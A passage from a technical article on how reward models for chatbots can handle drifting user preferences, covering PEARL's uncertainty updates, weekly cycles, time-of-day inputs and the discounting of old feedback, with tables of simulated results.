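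The uncertainty comes from a matrix M and a list of features g, which the network computes from the user and the response: σ = √(gᵀMg). In the standard method, each rating reduces uncertainty about similar cases, and nothing raises it again. PEARL can raise it when the latest error is larger than the user's running average:

$$M\leftarrow M+\eta\,(r-\hat r)^2\,g\,g^{\top}$$

The constant η controls how much the uncertainty increases, and a cap stops it from exceeding its starting level. If a user switches from wanting short answers to wanting long ones, the system should become less certain about length without forgetting that the user values accuracy.

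Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested this on PRISM, the dataset that Sana and colleagues used for their citizens' panels. They simulated drift by inverting some users' ratings, so that a user's favourite responses became their least favourite. The table shows the average rating of the chosen responses after ten passes through the data:

| Users with inverted ratings | PEARL | Always choosing the highest prediction | Model never updated | Random choice |
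|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.681 | 0.684 | 0.664 | 0.554 |
| 25% | 0.651 | 0.631 | 0.604 | 0.548 |
| 50% | 0.641 | 0.601 | 0.541 | 0.542 |
| 75% | 0.667 | 0.621 | 0.480 | 0.537 |

With half the users inverted, the best sliding window, which used only the latest 1,000 interactions, scored 0.560. PEARL beat uniform forgetting by about 3 to 10 points. The researchers also proved that the overhead of adapting grows with the number of users who changed, rather than the total number.

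The results after one pass are weaker, but they are closer to live use, where each conversation happens only once. With a quarter of users inverted, always choosing the highest prediction beat PEARL by 1.3 points. With half inverted, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and PEARL had a clear lead only with three-quarters inverted. Inverting every rating reverses a user's taste for accuracy as well as for length, so the experiment is a good test of forgetting for some users but a weaker test of forgetting only some of a user's tastes.

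PEARL also needs frequent ratings from identifiable people. Its analysis uses about 33 interactions per user. Someone who sends ten messages a day and rates one in a thousand would take about nine years to supply that many. The error tracker can respond to a change after a single rating, but a mistaken tap will affect it just as quickly.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) instead uses a reward model that infers current preferences from a few example choices without retraining. The choices alone don't contain enough information to recover the reward scores, so the method also uses how long people took to decide. In a chatbot log, that time would also include reading the responses and perhaps doing something unrelated.

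### When the old pattern comes back

Forgetting works badly when the old users are about to return. Suppose a developer gets equal amounts of feedback every day and retrains early on Monday, before any of that day's feedback arrives. With a daily discount of 0.5, Sunday's feedback has a weight of 1, Saturday's 0.5, Friday's 0.25 and so on. Weekend feedback gets 76% of the total weight, although it makes up 29% of the feedback.

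| Daily discount | Weekend's weight on Monday morning | Weekend's weight on Saturday morning | Time for a rating's weight to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 76% | 2% | 1 day |
| 0.9 | 36% | 22% | 6.6 days |
| 0.99 | 29% | 28% | 69 days |

Weekend users therefore influence the model most as the working week begins and least on Saturday morning. In the earlier example based on Anthropic's figures, a policy trained on the weekday log wrote the warm response B 55% of the time, and one trained on the weekend log wrote it 88%. With a discount of 0.5, Monday's model writes it 83% of the time and Saturday's 56%, so each group of users gets a model suited to the other group.

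The guarantee for non-stationary DPO doesn't help here. Its V adds up every change in preference, so a taste that changes every evening and changes back every morning increases V every day. If V grows in proportion to the amount of feedback, the bound gets larger as the log gets longer. PEARL might have a similar problem with a person who wants terse answers at work and warm ones at home, because it could mistake each switch for a change of taste.

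### Whole weeks

The simplest remedy is to make every window a whole number of weeks. A ten-day window contains four weekend days (40%) if it ends on a Sunday, but only two (20%) if it ends on a Friday. A 14-day window always contains four (29%). A developer who wants to discount older feedback can do so by week, giving each day of the latest week a weight of 1, each day of the week before 0.8, and so on.

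Training on a window of whole weeks works without any knowledge of how weekday and weekend users differ. But it produces one compromise model for the whole week, and busy days still count for more unless the developer also weights the days. It also responds slowly, since even a one-week window contains feedback that is three or four days old on average. Yearly cycles remain too, because a window that covered term time and summer equally would have to be a year long, and by then some of the feedback might be out of date for other reasons.

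### The hour and weekday as inputs

A developer can instead keep the old feedback and tell the reward model when each rating arrived. Last month's Sundays can then help predict next Sunday's ratings. The hour h needs a circular code, such as

$$\left(\sin\frac{2\pi h}{24},\;\cos\frac{2\pi h}{24}\right)$$

so that the model treats 11 p.m. and midnight as neighbours.

Son and colleagues added the time step to each prompt, but this didn't meaningfully improve ordinary DPO. One possible reason is that they tested at step 101, which never appeared in training. Unlike step numbers, hours and weekdays recur, so a few weeks of training data will include Sunday evenings. Training could still fail to separate the effect of Sunday evening from that of a product launch that happened on one.

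The developer must also decide which hour to give the reward model when using it to train a policy. In the noon-and-evening example, with β at 0.1, the choice has a large effect:

| Hour given to the reward model | Policy writes B | Noon users who get the response they prefer | Evening users who get the response they prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always noon | 17% | 53% | 43% |
| Always evening | 99% | 46% | 61% |
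| Average of the two scores | 81% | 48% | 57% |
| Actual hour, which the policy also receives | 17% at noon, 99% in the evening | 53% | 61% |

If the policy can't tell what time it is, the developer's best option is to average the scores across hours, weighting each hour by its share of the target population. Using each prompt's original hour gives a similar average, weighted by when people sent that prompt. The hour is most useful when the policy also receives it as an input.

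Even then, the hour is only a rough substitute for knowing who is asking. If the policy could distinguish work users from leisure users, 62% of noon users and 67% of evening users would get the response they prefer. A policy that relies on the hour may also stop writing terse answers in the evening, so the developer would get no evening feedback on them and couldn't notice if tastes changed.

### Separate models and slower updates

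Using a separate model for each period, as with Eichner and colleagues' block-wise averages, prevents day and night feedback from repeatedly shifting a single model in different directions. But the style of responses may change suddenly when the system switches models, and it is unclear which model to use for a period the developer didn't plan for, such as a public holiday on a Tuesday.

The same difficulty arises in systems that decide when to pass a case to a human expert. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, note that radiologists and other experts can become less accurate during the day. They compare a separate deferral rule for each time step with a single model that receives the expert's recent record. In their simulations, both did better than a system that ignored time, but the separate rules needed an extra assumption, such as reusing the last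 rule, to handle times beyond those in training. A chatbot's reward model could similarly receive a summary of the last few hours' ratings, which would help it adjust to unscheduled events. But raters' tastes are not the same as experts' accuracy, and the summary would depend on who had recently chosen to rate.

Slower updates reduce the daily swing without timestamps or knowledge of the cycle, as in the earlier example of a policy updated at noon and in the evening. But they also make the policy slower to follow lasting changes. If each update moves the policy one-tenth of the remaining distance, it takes 22 updates, or 11 days, to complete 90% of a lasting change. If each update moves it half the remaining distance, it takes two days.

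A related method penalises a new version for moving away from earlier policies. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning, describes this as balancing current preferences against behaviour the developer has already validated. The penalty could stop feedback from casual summer chats from erasing what a model learned in term time, but it would also preserve old faults.

A developer can check for this kind of forgetting before the old users return. *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems* (Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre, 2025) proposes scoring retrained recommenders on how well they retain past patterns and how quickly they adapt to new ones. A chatbot developer could test August's model on stored comparisons from the previous September. A large drop in accuracy would be a warning that the model may do badly in the coming term, although some of the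 drop might come from real changes in taste since then.

### Matching the remedy to the drift

The right treatment of old feedback depends mainly on whether the old users, requests or tastes will return:

| What has changed | What to do with old feedback |
|---|---|
| The mix of known groups among raters | Keep it and reweight the groups to match the target population |
| Requests, while the best answer to each stays the same | Keep it and add examples of the new requests |
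| Users or tastes, on a daily or weekly schedule | Keep whole cycles, and add the hour and weekday if the policy can use them |
| Most users' tastes, permanently | Discount it by whole weeks, faster if the change is large |
| Some users' tastes, permanently | Discount it for those users, if they rate often enough to identify |

Reducing the weight of old feedback is safer than deleting it when the developer can't tell whether a change will reverse. If students stop using a chatbot in June and return in September, a developer that kept the spring feedback can restore its weight. If a privacy policy requires deleting the feedback before then, the developer could still keep the spring version of the reward model, provided the policy allows it.
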